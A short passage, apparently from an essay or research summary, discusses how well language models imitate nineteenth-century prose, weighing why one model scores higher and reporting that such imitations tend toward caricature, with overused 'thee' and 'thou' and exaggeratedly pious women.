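GPT-6 Astra's higher scores show that a modern model can imitate a period well even when it knows what followed. They don't show that later knowledge helps, because Astra is also a much stronger model and reasons before it answers. Underwood and colleagues found that the imitations tend towards caricature. Characters in the imitated nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real ones would not, and the women can be exaggeratedly pious.
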